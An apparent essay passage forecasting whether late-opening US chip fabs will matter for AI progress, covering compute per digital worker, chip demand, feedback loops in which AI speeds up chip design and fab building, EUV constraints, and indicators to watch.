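Even if AI can do most office work in a laboratory test, it can't do that work across the economy without enough chips. The number needed depends on how much computing one digital worker uses, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. In the podcast interview with Patel, the host mentions that some estimates put the human brain at about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100. The comparison is very loose, and the brain appears to have far more memory.

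How much late capacity matters depends on how much computing power each digital worker needs. On the middle path, companies would have sold about 245 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 and nearly a billion by the end of 2030. If each digital worker needs one H100-equivalent, about three quarters of those billion workers would arrive in 2029 and 2030, and plants that open in 2029–2032 would supply chips at a very useful time. If a digital worker needs only a hundredth of an H100, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could already support two billion workers, and late plants would matter much less.

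More efficient software might not reduce demand for chips. When AI work gets cheaper, people find more of it worth doing, and companies may spend the savings on more capable models that use more computation per task. The high rental price of the H100 suggests this has happened so far. Demand could stop responding this way once AI has done the most valuable work, but there is little sign of that in 2026.

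Robots doing physical work would also add to demand for chips. Patel expects large models in data centers to do much of the robots' planning, but each robot would still need its own chip, preferably from a leading-edge process because battery power is limited. Millions of robots would compete with data centers for the same wafers. Samsung's plant in Taylor has only a small part in data center supply, but Tesla wants chips from it mainly for cars and robots, so the plant could matter more after AI becomes transformative than before.

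The main objection is that an early lead in AI research may decide the important outcomes before the economy has changed much. If AI squeezes three years of progress into one, a six-month lead equals 18 months of progress at the old pace, and at Davidson's upper figure it equals five years. The leading company might use that advantage to win markets, gain military power or prevent rivals from catching up. New fabs in Arizona would then still make valuable chips, but the leader would already have decided how those chips would be used.

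Such a lead may not be so final. Lifland and colleagues expect that, if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. But a stolen model is only as useful as the chips available to run it, and fabs can't be copied quickly. If software spreads this way, the balance between countries would depend more on how many chips each can make, and late plants would add to that number.

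The other reason is that governments might slow AI down. The forecast for 2027 assumes they don't, but Lifland and colleagues are themselves calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe. A three-year pause from late 2027 would move the critical years to 2030 or later, when several more Arizona fabs would be running. But a long pause might also reduce chip orders, and TSMC has made its building schedule conditional on demand.

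Continued demand seems a good reason to expect late plants to have customers, but a weaker reason to expect those plants to influence how AI turns out, unless the software loop runs slowly or its results spread quickly.

### Whether AI could speed up fab building

If AI becomes very capable in 2027 or 2028, it might help companies finish fabs sooner than currently scheduled. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes two feedback loops that involve chips, in addition to the software loop.

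- In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. These provide more computing power, which runs more or better AI, which then designs still better chips.
- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and the machines inside them. The extra chips run more AI, which can build more factories.

"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" uses the term "AI-technology explosion" for rapid progress driven by software and chip technology, and "full-stack explosion" for progress also driven by chip production. Either could happen even if the software feedback loop can't sustain rapid progress on its own. In that case, chips would limit AI, and fabs would matter more.

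The chip-technology loop should work faster because existing fabs can make chips with better designs using the same manufacturing process. AI should be able to speed up chip design, since much of it is engineering work done on computers, but fabrication and testing would still take months. An onshore fab that opened late would benefit from better designs as much as any other fab.

AI already saves time in chip design and mask-making. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that its AlphaChip system had helped lay out three generations of Google's TPUs. Nvidia said the same year that TSMC had started using Nvidia's cuLitho software in production to calculate photomask patterns, and that adding generative AI made the calculation about twice as fast. These gains are not evidence that AI can halve the time it takes to build a new fab, install its equipment and get it ready for production.

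To roughly estimate how much time AI could save in the chip-production loop, suppose a company approves a typical American fab in December 2027 and has very capable AI to help.

| Assumption | Permits and design | Construction | First wafers | Ramp | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 14 months | 24 months | 4 months | 18 months | December 2032 |
| AI speeds up planning and the ramp | 4 months | 24 months | 4 months | 9 months | May 2031 |
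| AI also brings construction to Taiwan's pace | 4 months | 13 months | 4 months | 9 months | June 2030 |

The savings in the second row are generous guesses, because officials would have to approve permits in four months. Even the date in the last row is two and a half years after approval, which is a very long time when three years of AI progress happen in one.

AI could help sooner at fabs already under construction. At TSMC's third Arizona fab, for example, engineers will probably spend much of 2028 finding faults in a process that is new to the site. A capable AI could compare data from thousands of machines and suggest corrections. It could also replace some of the expertise of engineers in Taiwan, which would make the fab more valuable as insurance against a disruption there.

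AI would still have to wait months for each wafer. Better scheduling could reduce the time wafers wait for a free machine, but it can't shorten the chemical reactions and heating. If AI cut the time per wafer from four months to three, engineers could test four full rounds of corrections a year instead of three. AI would probably help more by learning more from each round, so that the factory needed fewer rounds.

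EUV tools are harder to speed up. According to Patel, each has around 18 mirrors made of extremely thin layers, and a small defect in those layers can ruin the result. To supply 100 tools a year, Zeiss and its partners would need to make about 1,800 mirrors. Patel thinks that Zeiss probably has fewer than 1,000 people working on them, all highly specialized, and that ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies. After building a tool in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer, reassembles it and tests it again, which takes many months. AI could pass on some of the specialists' knowledge, but people or robots would still have to polish the mirrors.

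Improving existing tools looks more promising. ASML is working to raise the power of their light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which would let each tool expose wafers faster. If AI helped ASML increase throughput by 20% across 600 installed tools, the gain would equal 120 new tools, or more than a year of planned production. ASML's engineers could install the upgrades in existing buildings.

Faster construction would not clearly favor the subsidized plants. If AI cut the time to build a fab to two years, Taiwan, China and others could build faster too, and the plants that began early would lose much of their head start. Their advantage would last longest where they already had EUV tools and a working supply of materials.

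### What to watch

TSMC aims to start volume production at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027, which should be an early test of the schedule. It could take a year or two longer to answer the more important question of whether AI progress still depends on new chips.

| What to watch | Evidence that late plants won't matter | Evidence that they will |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress when chip deliveries are late | It keeps accelerating | It slows within months |
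| The lead of the top AI company | It grows once AI does most of the research | Rivals catch up, perhaps by theft |
| Rental prices for older AI chips | They fall as software becomes more efficient | They stay high while supply grows |
| Packaging of Arizona's AI dies | Most still goes to Taiwan in 2029 | Amkor or TSMC does it in Arizona from 2028 |
| Time from tool move-in to volume production at TSMC's third and fourth Arizona fabs | A year or more | About six months |
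| EUV output | ASML stays near 110 tools a year after 2028 | Output or tool speed rises well above plan |
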